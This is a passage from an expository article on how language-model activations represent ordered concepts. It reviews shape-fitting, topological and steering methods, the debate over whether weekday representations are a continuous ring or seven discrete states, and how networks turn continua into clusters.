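where the sums run over all pairs of held-out activations and dᵢⱼ is the ideal distance. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. A projection that sent every activation to the same point would score 0.

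They tested temporal expressions in sentences about three people, followed by a question such as who was born first. Their main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B, meaning versions with extra training to follow instructions. They also tested the versions without this training and two larger Llama models. The scores below are for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, from activations at the end of the prompt:

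| Labels | Line | Logarithmic line | Semicircle | Circle | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | 1.73 | 1.31 | 2.04 | 2.21 | 0.46 |
| Times of day | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Events from 1900 to 2000 | 1.91 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 1.67 | 0.62 |
| Durations | 1.63 | 2.71 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Frequencies, such as "every day" | 2.14 | 3.70 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 1.13 |
| Seasons | 6.13 | 6.06 | 6.29 | 5.98 | 6.42 |
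| Parts of the day | 6.05 | 6.13 | 6.35 | 6.37 | 6.54 |

The best-fitting shapes are mostly the expected ones. Dates and times fit a circle best, historical events a semicircle, and durations and frequencies a logarithmic line, while seasons and parts of the day are best described as clusters. Tiblias and colleagues caution that the logarithmic line may be an artefact of the data, because their labels for time intervals were logarithmically spaced.

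The margins are often small. Across the seven models that they resampled, the circle beat the semicircle for dates by 0.07 to 0.23. They first split the data ten ways, repeated this five times, and used a Friedman test to check whether the shapes' ranks differed at all and a Nemenyi test to find which pairs differed. For most tasks, the winner was not clearly better than the shapes in second to fourth place. They then drew 500 random resamples of the data, and the winner became significantly better than every alternative for all tasks but one. This shows that the ranking is stable, but the p-values overstate the evidence because the resamples are not independent experiments. They all come from the same activations, at most 500 for each model and task.

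The exception was a question about warm and cold months, which has only two labels. Two clusters have no order, so almost any shape fits them equally well. The circle scored 0 only because its formula gives the labels 0 and 1 a distance of zero.

To check for artefacts, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and tested the winning shape again. Scores usually fell sharply. For dates, they fell by 0.93 in Llama 3.2 3B and by 2.08 in Qwen. But for times of day, Qwen's score fell by only 0.07, so the circle fitted the real labels barely better than the shuffled ones. Qwen's activations did show a clear circle earlier in the prompt, though, at the time expression. The prompts also mentioned another time, and the researchers suggest that the two representations interfered with each other by the end.

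SMDS also ranks only the shapes that the researcher proposes, so one of them always comes first, even if they all fit badly. In the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, a circle ranked first for events from 1900 to 2000, even though those years don't form a cycle. Its scores were only 0.88 and 0.84, and both models answered about 1% of the questions correctly.

Even a good score doesn't show that the curve is closed, because W can ignore most of the activation and a linear projection can bring the ends of an open curve together. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers never closes, yet projecting it along its axis gives a circle. A projection can't open a closed curve, because it sends identical activations to the same point. A good score therefore shows that the activations contain a cyclic coordinate, but they may also contain a linear one.

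The method also doesn't test for gaps. Seven clusters around a ring have the same ideal distances between their labels as seven points on a continuous circle. The cluster shape doesn't help, because it requires every pair of clusters to be equally far apart. In three dimensions, at most four clusters can meet that requirement, so the low cluster score for dates was inevitable. The high scores for seasons show that a projection can place all the dates of one season close together. The same dates may still form a continuous curve in the full space.

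Tiblias and colleagues also tested a closed surface, the sphere, on cities. It scored 2.14 to 2.29 in the three main models, better than a plane, a cylinder or distances measured along the Earth's surface. But there are no cities in the middle of the Pacific, so the activations can fit the sphere's distances well without covering a complete sphere.

### Finding gaps and loops with persistent homology

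Persistent homology is a method for finding gaps and loops without labels or a proposed shape. It links every pair of points within a chosen distance and fills in each triangle whose three corners are all linked. As the distance increases from zero, the method records when separate pieces join, when loops appear and when triangles fill them. Gaps and loops that last over a long range of distances reflect the overall shape of the data, while brief ones usually come from small irregularities.

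Seven tight clusters evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 can be treated as seven points, with two points linked when the distance between them is no more than a chosen threshold. Neighbours are 2 sin(π/7) = 0.868 apart, so the points are separate below that threshold and join into a loop when it is reached. At 1.564, clusters two steps apart also link, but the triangles this creates leave the middle open. At 1.950, clusters three steps apart link, so every pair is linked and the triangles cover the middle.

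A densely filled ring of the same size also has a long-lived loop, which fills in at √3 = 1.732, the side of the smallest triangle that has its corners on the circle and contains the circle's centre. The loop therefore appears in both the ring and the clusters. They can be told apart because the ring's points join into one piece almost immediately, while the clusters stay separate for longer.

| Set of points | Separate pieces last until | Loop lasts |
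|---|---|---|
| Seven tight clusters around a circle | 0.868 | from 0.868 to 1.950 |
| Filled ring | nearly 0 | from nearly 0 to 1.732 |
| Filled ring with one sixth missing | nearly 0 | from 1 to 1.732 |
| Filled straight line | nearly 0 | no loop |
| Seven tight clusters in a row, 0.868 apart | 0.868 | no loop |
| Seven tight clusters, every pair 0.868 apart | 0.868 | no loop |

The incomplete ring is a horseshoe with a narrow mouth, so it produces a loop only once the linking distance is large enough to bridge the mouth. The last two sets give identical results because persistent homology shows that clusters are separate but not how they are ordered. Telling these two sets apart requires comparing the distances between clusters.

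A calculation that tells loops, lines and clusters apart has to use individual activations, because averaging the activations for each weekday would leave seven separate points, whatever lay between them. The inputs matter just as much, because if every prompt names a day and none describes a time between two days, a gap in the activations may reflect the prompts rather than the network.

Scatter makes real gaps harder to see. If each of the seven clusters had a radius of 0.2, the nearest edges of neighbouring clusters would be only 0.47 apart. A single stray activation halfway between two clusters would also halve the distance at which they join. Because context adds variation in many other directions, researchers may want to reduce the dimension first. A supervised projection is a bad choice because it can create the gaps the test is supposed to find.

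### Finding an end from the neighbours

Persistent homology gives the same result for a short filled line and a long one, and it doesn't locate their ends. To find the ends, one can look at each point's neighbours.

Suppose points fill a line evenly. If a point is more than r from either end, its neighbours within a distance r lie equally on both sides, so their average position is the point itself. If a point is at a distance t from an end, where t is less than r, its neighbours extend only t towards that end but r the other way, so their average is shifted away from the end by (r − t)/2. This shift is largest at the end itself, where it is r/2. On an evenly filled circle, no point has such a shift along the curve.

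Uneven density and curvature also shift the average. If the density of points along the line is proportional to 1 + cx, the average position of the neighbours of an interior point at x = 0 shifts by cr²/3 towards the denser side. On a curve with radius of curvature R, it shifts by about r²/6R towards the inside of the bend. Halving r reduces both of these shifts to a quarter, but reduces the shift at an end only to a half. Repeating the calculation with a smaller r can therefore distinguish an end from a bend or a change in density, if enough neighbours remain.

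Many concept families do not meet that condition. If an interior point has six neighbours at random positions within r, their average typically falls about 0.24r from the point by chance. Among a hundred points, a few would then look like ends. With twenty neighbours, the typical shift is about 0.13r and false ends become rare. The 365 dates of the year may be enough, but twelve months or 26 letters are not. Collecting more sentences about each letter adds activations but no new letters, so the gaps along the line remain.

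An established method for finding boundary points counts each point's reverse neighbours, which are the points that have it among their k nearest neighbours. With evenly spaced points on a line and k = 10, an interior point far from the ends has ten reverse neighbours and an end point has five. This method also needs dense samples. With k = 2, the counts are two and one, and a small irregularity in spacing can erase the difference. In high-dimensional data, some points have very many reverse neighbours and others almost none for reasons unrelated to edges, so a low count in raw activations is weak evidence of a boundary.

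Scatter from context also affects both methods. If the activations of sentences about the same temperature differ by more than r, most neighbours of an activation differ from it in context rather than temperature. The activations then form a thick cloud with an edge on every side. Averaging activations over contexts first can avoid this.

### The order of the tests

For a new concept family, a sensible order is:

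1. Collect activations for the whole family, including values between the named ones, and vary the rest of the sentence independently of the value.
2. Compare the distance between the first and last values with the distances between neighbours, in the full activation space. Use PCA plots to spot possible shapes and mislabelled data.
3. Look for gaps with persistent homology, before any supervised projection. If the pieces stay separate over a long range of distances, the recorded activations form clusters, and a loop through them is only an arrangement of clusters.
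4. If there are no such gaps, look for a loop and for ends. Where an end appears, add values beyond it if the concept has any.
5. Compare open and closed shapes with SMDS, and repeat the comparison with shuffled labels. This step adds information about spacing, such as whether a scale is logarithmic.

All five steps work on recorded activations, so none of them can show whether the network uses the shape. A gap or a loop may have no effect on later layers or on the answer. To find out, researchers have to change activations while the network runs.

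Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to Llama 3.2 3B's activations in the two-dimensional subspace that SMDS had found for dates, and the model's accuracy fell. The same kind of noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect until the subspace had about 100 dimensions. The model therefore uses information in the date subspace, but the noise could have done the same damage if the dates lay on a line or in clusters. Testing the shape requires more targeted changes, such as moving an activation along the proposed curve or across a gap and checking whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

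## Do the weekdays form a ring or seven separate states?

Three groups have changed weekday activations while a network ran. They agree that the days lie in calendar order around a loop, but disagree about whether the points between two days are meaningful too, as the continuous manifold assumption holds. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found a circle and took it to reflect continuous time. Wurgaft and colleagues steered smoothly around the circle. Gupta and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that it behaves more like seven separate states.

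### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two openly available language models, prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They tested seven days with seven offsets, for a total of 49 prompts. Mistral completed 31 correctly and Llama 29. GPT-2 completed only 8 correctly, although its activations also contain a weekday circle, so the circle alone is not enough to do the arithmetic.

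To change the day, the researchers reduced the activation at the day's token to five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day k. During a run, they moved the activation to another day's point on this circle and set the rest of it to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. Two dimensions out of thousands therefore hold nearly everything about the day that the task needs. But every swap ended on one of the seven day points, so the result doesn't show whether anything lies between them.

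Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to positions off these points, at 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius. At layer 5 of Mistral, the top-ranked answer depended mainly on the angle. This doesn't settle the matter either, because the top-ranked answer is a single word and has to switch abruptly somewhere between two days even if the representation is continuous.

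In the first plots by Engels and colleagues, the days sat in clusters at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between neighbours, which favours separate states. To test continuity directly, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" and "very late on Tuesday" and plotted the activations from layer 30, near the end of the network. The activations for early phrases shifted towards the previous day and those for late phrases towards the next. However, they relied on the plot alone and did not compare the shifts with those from phrases unrelated to time, or test whether later layers use them.

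### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one spline through the activation centroids at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B and another through the network's average output distributions. The outputs for weekdays form a loop too, because a question whose answer is Friday also gives some probability to Thursday and Saturday. For every pair of values, they compared the distance along the output curve with the distance along the activation curve, and then with the straight-line distance between the activations. The table gives the correlations:

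| Family | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Distance along the curve predicts the outputs better than straight-line distance does in all four families. Part of this advantage follows from how distance along a curve is calculated. It is the sum of the curve's steps, so two curves that visit the same values in the same order, with fairly even steps, will have nearly proportional distances. The distances are also measured between centroids, so the correlations give no information about the parts of the curve between them.

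In their steering experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the stretches between centroids by moving the activation from one centroid to another in 50 steps and averaging the outputs over 16 prompts. When they followed the curve from Monday to Thursday, for example, probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. When they followed a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token sometimes became more likely than any single day.

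The curve is clearly the better path for steering, but a path through Tuesday's centroid should produce Tuesday whether or not the days are separate states. Only the gradual change from each day to the next favours a continuous ring, and this is weak evidence at layer 28. Few of the 32 layers remain after that point, so the output follows the activation closely, and gradually blending almost any two activations would probably blend their outputs gradually too. Averaging over prompts can also make the change look gradual when each prompt jumps at a slightly different point.

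### Steps at layer 2

Gupta and colleagues built the same kind of spline but steered much earlier, at layer 2, in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. Their main prompts were 20 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", each repeated for all seven days. They avoided questions about days because these nearly force the network to name one, which could itself make the response discrete. Llama puts 74% of its probability on the seven day names when answering a weekday question, but only 2% at the end of the ordinary sentences.

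For a sentence with activation a about day s, the steered activation is

x = a + σ(u) − c_s,

where c_s is the centroid of day s and σ(u) is the point at position u on the spline. The formula removes the average for the sentence's own day and adds a point on the ring, so the rest of the sentence's contribution stays in place.

Equal steps around the ring then changed the output very little near each day and a lot between days, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase. This contrast grew from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother curve, in line with Wurgaft and colleagues' result.

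Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the weekday questions that Wurgaft and colleagues had used. Steering the day's token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the answer position at layer 28 was smooth. The forced choice of a day therefore does not cause the steps. However, the comparison changes two things at once, because the first activation holds the day in the question and the second holds the day in the answer. The two are hard to separate with these prompts. Steering the answer position did not work before layer 18, and steering the day's token had stopped working by layer 22.

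Both results can therefore be correct, since they concern different activations. Separate states are also unsurprising at layer 2, because each of the seven names is a single token in all three models, and after so few layers the activation probably still represents mostly the token itself.

### Stable regions

The staircase resembles an effect that Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues described for activations in general in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They took pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word, blended the two activations after the first layer in small steps, and recorded how far the network's final activation moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the final activation hardly moved at first, then jumped, then hardly moved again. The flat stretches are stable regions, which other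 researchers call plateaus. For a sentence about opening a dusty book, ending in either "mist" or "dust", the change was nearly even, as if both prompts' activations lay in one region.

Networks with random weights had no such regions. The boundaries sharpened during training and were sharper in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

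Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge*, traced the effect to GPT-2 Large's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately. Holding the MLP outputs constant during the blending removed the plateaus. Doing the same with the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference. The plateaus became flatter and their boundaries sharper with each additional layer between the blending and the measurement.

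This probably explains much of the disagreement between steering at layer 2 and steering at layer 28. Almost the whole network can sharpen the steps after layer 2, but only the last few layers can after layer 28. It also means the steps describe how later layers treat positions on the ring, and don't directly show which positions the activations occupy at layer 2.

### Seven low points

Gupta and colleagues measured this sensitivity at each position by computing the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes with each coordinate of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a random unit direction v in n dimensions, the average of ‖Jv‖² is ‖J‖²/n, so the norm measures the typical response to a small push in a random direction.

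They evaluated the norm in Llama on a grid that covered the ring, its interior and some space outside it. It had seven low points around the ring, one at each day, and outside the ring these continued outwards as seven valleys, the "spokes" of the paper's title. They also measured the response to pushes in specific directions, in all three models. The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

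| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, outside the space of the seven centroids | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The large contrasts are all along the ring, which is the most relevant direction because moving along it turns one day into another. In other directions, Llama is only 9 to 14% more sensitive between the days than at them, and GPT-2 XL shows no difference. The pattern is therefore strong in two models and weak in the third.

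The seven low points could merely reflect the seven day names in the output vocabulary, because steering around the ring changes the scores of these names a great deal, even where none of them is a likely next word. Gupta and colleagues removed 14 tokens from the output, each name with and without a leading space, and measured the change in the rest. The effect was much smaller but still had seven peaks.

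The scores of individual tokens also count against the objection. Each day name responded most strongly near its own day, so no single name produced a pattern of seven. The most regular sevenfold patterns came from tokens unrelated to weekdays, whose output vectors were no closer to those of the day names than random tokens' vectors were. The day names therefore account for a substantial part of the pattern's size but not its shape.

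### Does low sensitivity mark natural activations?

Gupta and colleagues treat an activation's low sensitivity as a sign that activations like it occur naturally. If this is right, ordinary inputs don't produce activations in the sensitive stretches between the days. They acknowledge that the link is uncertain, and the other evidence is mixed.

Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) report supporting evidence in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They built artificial activations from the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and these lacked the plateaus that surround real activations.

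But Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, got a different result with other artificial activations. They drew some from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and made others by shuffling each coordinate among real activations. Both kinds lay in regions of low sensitivity, as real activations do, so the sensitivity at a single point did not distinguish them from real ones.

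The paths between pairs of activations did differ. Sensitivity rose to a barrier between two real activations, while two artificial ones usually shared a single region of low sensitivity. The height of the barrier separated real pairs from artificial pairs with a score of 0.94 to 0.996 across three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Finlayson and colleagues call the low regions basins and argue that the layers correct errors by drawing activations into them.

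These basins also matter for behaviour. Finlayson and colleagues steered English text towards Chinese, choosing the steering strength for each activation so that the activation landed at the bottom of the neighbouring basin. On text from a new source, 6.6% of the resulting tokens were non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength.

The low sensitivity at each weekday is weak evidence that the days are separate states. The barriers between days are better evidence, because they suggest that later layers treat neighbouring days as separate. But Finlayson and colleagues found their barriers between tokens picked at random from documents, so a barrier may only mean that two tokens differ. A good control would be two neighbouring values of a continuous quantity, such as 70 and 71 degrees. If a barrier separates those too, the barriers between weekdays are little evidence that the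 concept itself is discrete.

The "mist" and "dust" example suggests that similar words need not have a barrier between them. But the example comes from a model with half a billion parameters, and Janiak and colleagues saw less difference between similar and dissimilar prompts in larger models of the same family. Finlayson and colleagues also expect more complicated structure among very similar activations, such as those of one token in slightly different contexts, which may form a low-dimensional manifold of their own.

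The effect of a push also depends on its direction. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) compared directions in six models. Some directions were the difference between the average activations of two sets of matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Pushing activations from ordinary text in these directions usually had more effect than pushing them in random directions. It also had modestly more effect than pushing them along mixtures of two such directions. By the paper's fitted formula, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5% larger to have the same effect as a push along one of them.

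The step from Monday's centroid to Tuesday's is also a difference between averages of matched prompts, so the network would probably respond strongly to it even at a natural activation. High sensitivity along the ring is therefore not enough to show that a position is unnatural. The ratios in the table partly avoid this problem because each compares the effect of the same kind of push at the days with its effect between them.

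### Looking for something between the days

A more direct approach is to look for inputs whose activations fall between two days. Time of day could provide them, since 11 p.m. on Monday is closer to 1 a.m. on Tuesday than to noon on Monday. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", using 22 clock hours and all seven days, and recorded the activation at the day's token.

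The hours varied mostly along a direction at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday ring, and 99.8% of the variation among the averages for different hours lay outside that plane. The network thus seems to represent the day and the hour separately. If the ring represented continuous time, the hours just before and after midnight would meet halfway between two days.

Early hours shifted activations slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had seen in Mistral. Clock times shifted them by at most 6.30 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the hours filled the arcs between days, hours near midnight would lie at least 20 degrees from the day's centre. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

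Even a small shift might matter if later layers used it, so Gupta and colleagues steered the day's token in 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They calculated the predicted hour from the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time. Moving the token along the ring, up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). They then took the average difference between late and early phrases, removed its component along the ring, and pushed the token equally far in the remaining direction. This moved the prediction 1.1 hours later, or 1.8 hours earlier when reversed. The experiment could therefore detect an effect on time, and the finding that moving along the ring had almost no effect is the strongest evidence against reading the arcs as time of day.

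The arcs could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Wurgaft and colleagues' smooth steering fits this idea, because the output splits its probability between two days at the point halfway between them. Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", using five levels of preference between the two days. They measured the activation's angle around the ring and its distance from the centre at the final full stop.

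As the preference between the two days became more even, the activations moved towards the centre. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21 to 27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day, but their angle to the nearest day's spoke hardly changed. An average of the two days' activations would also lie inside the ring, but at an angle halfway between the two days. When the sentence favoured the other of the two days, 76 to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

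The results are clearest for days two or three apart, but these pairs are less useful. Tuesday is halfway along the arc from Monday to Wednesday, so there is little reason to expect a network to represent uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday at that point. Neighbouring days are a better test because no other day lies on the arc between them, but their two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

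Time and uncertainty are only two candidates, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary text. They collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a day name, and used a third of them to find the plane of the ring. In the remaining excerpts, activations for the same day were widely scattered at layer 28. Their typical distance from the day's average was 0.65 ring radii, compared with 0.90 between neighbouring days. The arcs look well filled on a plot.

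Most of this scatter came from the context rather than the day. For each excerpt, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removes any shift the context gives all seven days alike. The scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii, and seven clusters appeared. If the remaining scatter is roughly Gaussian and equal in all directions, the midpoint between two neighboring days is nearly three standard deviations from each, so few activations would lie there.

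However, the sample leaves out phrases that put the time after the day, such as "Tuesday night" or "Friday morning", which are common in English. Every excerpt ends with the day, and these models read from left to right, so the activation can't reflect anything that follows. An intermediate value for such a phrase could appear only at a later token. Gupta and colleagues looked at later tokens and found that the ring shrinks there to about a tenth of its size, with little information about the day remaining. But they didn't select the excerpts for phrases about time, so intermediate values at later tokens remain possible.

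### A circle with empty arcs

Overall, the evidence favours seven separate states over a continuous ring, at least at the day's own token. If so, the weekdays do not form a closed surface, because their activations do not form a continuum.

The weekdays are still arranged in a circle. For every spline that Gupta and colleagues fitted, the shortest closed route through the seven centroids followed calendar order, and Karkada and colleagues' work on word statistics explains why such an order arises. Engels and colleagues' swaps also show that the circle is enough for later layers to determine the day. A researcher can therefore use angles on the ring to identify days and their neighbours, but shouldn't assume that an angle halfway between two days means anything.

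This conclusion doesn't easily extend to other concept families. Gupta and colleagues tested only the weekday ring, and they suggest that separate states may be especially likely there because the concept has only seven values. Text about colour or temperature gives a network many more intermediate values to represent. Gupta and colleagues leave such continuous concepts to future work.

### Does the model compute with the circle?

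Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days by adding ordinary numbers rather than by rotating around the circle. If a network did rotate, every angle it passed through might matter. They located the addition by searching for small subspaces that they could copy from one prompt to another with a predictable effect on the answer. At the last token of the prompt, the starting day and the number of days to add are still separate just before the MLP block of layer 18, and the answer has begun to form immediately after it.

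A probe recovers the circle throughout the network at the token that names the starting day or month, but at the last token it finds no reliable circle until layers 22 to 25, after the addition has taken place.

The copied activations also show that the sum does not wrap around. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from "six months after August" into a plain addition problem, Llama tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the month questions, the copied sum appeared in over 60% of cases, counting outputs like 114 that add a hundred. Sums of 9 and 21 gave different numbers, although both stand for September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

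Llama's mistakes fit this account too. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it answered 92% of weekday questions and 82% of month questions correctly. Most of these errors came on questions whose answers fall in the next cycle, which would be no harder than the others if Llama were using a rotation. For some questions with larger offsets, such as "twenty months after October", Llama computed the correct sum, 30, but named the wrong month.

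This is consistent with the swaps by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day at its own token, before the network copies it to the last token in layers 15 to 17. Any method of addition that starts from the new day would give the new answer. Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28, after the circle has reappeared at the end of the prompt and the sum is complete. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only forward addition. They did not trace how the model turns 14 into February, so the circle may still contribute to that last step.

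## When does a network turn a continuum into separate clusters?

Activations can form separate clusters for two reasons. Countries, classes of animals and probably weekdays are discrete, so their clusters reflect the concept. Temperatures and positions in space are continuous, so if their activations form clusters even when the inputs cover the whole range evenly, the network must have produced those clusters.

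### Categories as the corners of a simplex

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory for categories that are already separate. The theory concerns a language model's last step, which turns the final activation λ into probabilities for the next token. Each token y has a vector γ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)). Adding a vector ℓ to λ therefore multiplies the odds of "dog" against "cat" by exp(ℓ · (γ(dog) − γ(cat))).

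Suppose the vector ℓ represents "animal", meaning that adding it makes animal words more likely and has no other effect. Adding ℓ then leaves the odds of "dog" against "cat" unchanged, so ℓ has the same dot product with both words. By the same reasoning, all animal words share one dot product with ℓ, and all other words share another. Shifting the origin sets the value for non-animal words to zero. Park and colleagues use the value for animal words to give each concept's vector a length as well as a direction.

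A set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then has four vectors. Park and colleagues represent the set by the polytope with these vectors as its corners. Four corners that don't lie in one plane make a tetrahedron. In general, k corners that span k − 1 dimensions make a simplex. The group's poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, gives a condition for getting a simplex, which is roughly that the model can assign the categories any combination of probabilities.

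The theory also covers hierarchies. "Dog" and "robin" have the same dot product with the animal vector, so the difference between the bird and mammal vectors is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma and Llama 3 models, using over 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. They found the predicted right angles.

A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that the same geometry appears where it shouldn't. Running the original code on five categories of random objects also produced a simplex. Animal categories formed one even when random vectors replaced the trained token vectors. The vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions.

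The post attributes this result to two features of the method. Park and colleagues first apply a whitening transformation, which rescales the token vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. If there are at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and the predicted right angles then hold for any hierarchy, even an invented one. Gemma 2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

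Kiho Park, the paper's first author, answered the objection about right angles. He agrees that shuffled token vectors also produce them, and says this happens because every mammal word is also an animal word, so the two estimates share data. When he estimated the vectors from separate halves of the data, the right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the hierarchy is real. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces such hierarchies to the kind of statistic that Karkada and colleagues used to explain loops and lines.

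On the simplex, Park replies only that the contribution was to define vectors with a length, and that the polytopes follow from this. The objection therefore stands, and a simpler argument supports it. Any k points form a simplex unless they all lie in a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions. The seven weekday centroids almost certainly form a six-dimensional simplex, yet they still lie in order around a ring. A simplex alone is therefore not evidence against a loop, but equal distances between all its corners would be, because points on a loop have near and distant neighbours.

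The theory also assumes discreteness rather than explaining it. In the theory, a word either is an animal word or isn't, and if the representation is perfect, "penguin" is exactly as much a bird as "robin". The edges and interior of the polytope come from its definition, much as the arcs between weekdays came from a spline, and the theory doesn't predict whether activations occur there. Park and colleagues also restrict the theory to the final layer.

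*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives more direct evidence of clusters. It derived representations of everyday concepts from language models, and these representations formed clear clusters for categories such as animals and food. They also separated natural things from man-made ones. Clusters like these are to be expected when the categories are separate in the world.

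### Clusters without a gap

Even a single unit of a network can make a continuum look like clusters. Many networks use the function tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens out as its output approaches −1 or 1. Suppose the inputs x are spread evenly over [−1, 1] and the output is y = tanh(gx), where the gain g represents the size of the unit's weight.

| Gain g | Outputs beyond ±0.9 | Outputs between −0.5 and 0.5 | Widest gap between outputs for 1,000 evenly spaced inputs |
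|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 55% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 85% | 5.5% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 98.5% | 0.55% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.52 |

With g = 1, no output exceeds 0.76 in magnitude. With g = 10, about 85% of the inputs, those with |x| > 0.147, give outputs above 0.9 in magnitude. A histogram of these outputs would show two tall peaks with very little between them.

Yet the possible outputs form one unbroken interval for every g, because tanh is continuous. Only their density changes with g. At output y, it is 1/(2g(1 − y²)), the input density divided by the function's slope. With g = 10, the density is 0.05 at y = 0 and 2.5 at y = 0.99, about fifty times as high.

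Connectedness therefore depends only on which activations are possible, whereas clustering depends on how often each one occurs. A network can create clusters just by increasing a weight. A gap in a sample could come from a change in either property. At g = 1,000, persistent homology would find two pieces that stay separate over a long range of distances, but adding a hundred thousand more inputs would fill the gap. At g = 10, it would find a single piece straight away and miss the two peaks, so a density plot is also necessary.

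Nearly every operation in a standard network is continuous, so training can't make it split an interval of inputs into separate pieces. An exception is a model that routes each token to a few of many sub-networks, since the choice can change abruptly. But a network can merge values. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic tanh returns exactly 1 for any input above about 9. With g = 10, a tenth of the inputs would become exactly −1 or 1, and no later layer could separate the merged values.

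This guarantee is also weaker for text. A language model receives the numbers 70 and 71 as separate tokens, with no inputs between them to keep the activations connected.

### Noise drives units to their limits

Training can favour large gains because saturated units resist noise. If the input to a tanh unit varies by 0.5 in either direction, the output varies over a range of 0.92 when the input is centred on 0, but only 0.012 when it is centred on 3.

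Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, used this effect in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry their activation from each step to the next. The networks learned to check strings of letters against simple rules, such as having an even number of a's, or to add two numbers digit by digit. Each network had 20 recurrent tanh units. The researchers added noise to each unit's input in proportion to the unit's previous activation, so that unneeded units could stay at zero undisturbed.

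Without noise, a typical unit took values from −1 to 1, but with noise the active units stayed close to −1 or 1. In the network that added numbers in base 4, the activations fell into 14 compact clusters, and in a network that checked a rule about runs of a's and b's, they fell into 8. From any cluster, a given next symbol always led to the same next cluster. The network worked as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. Some of the 8 clusters were interchangeable, and merging these left 5 states, the minimum an automaton needs to check that rule.

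The clusters were also stable. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández randomly pushed activations out of them, the activations converged on cluster centres again within a few steps. The networks remained perfectly accurate on strings of a million symbols, although they were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols. An LSTM began to make errors on the same rule after about 300,000 symbols. The basins that Finlayson and colleagues describe in language models would work in a similar way.

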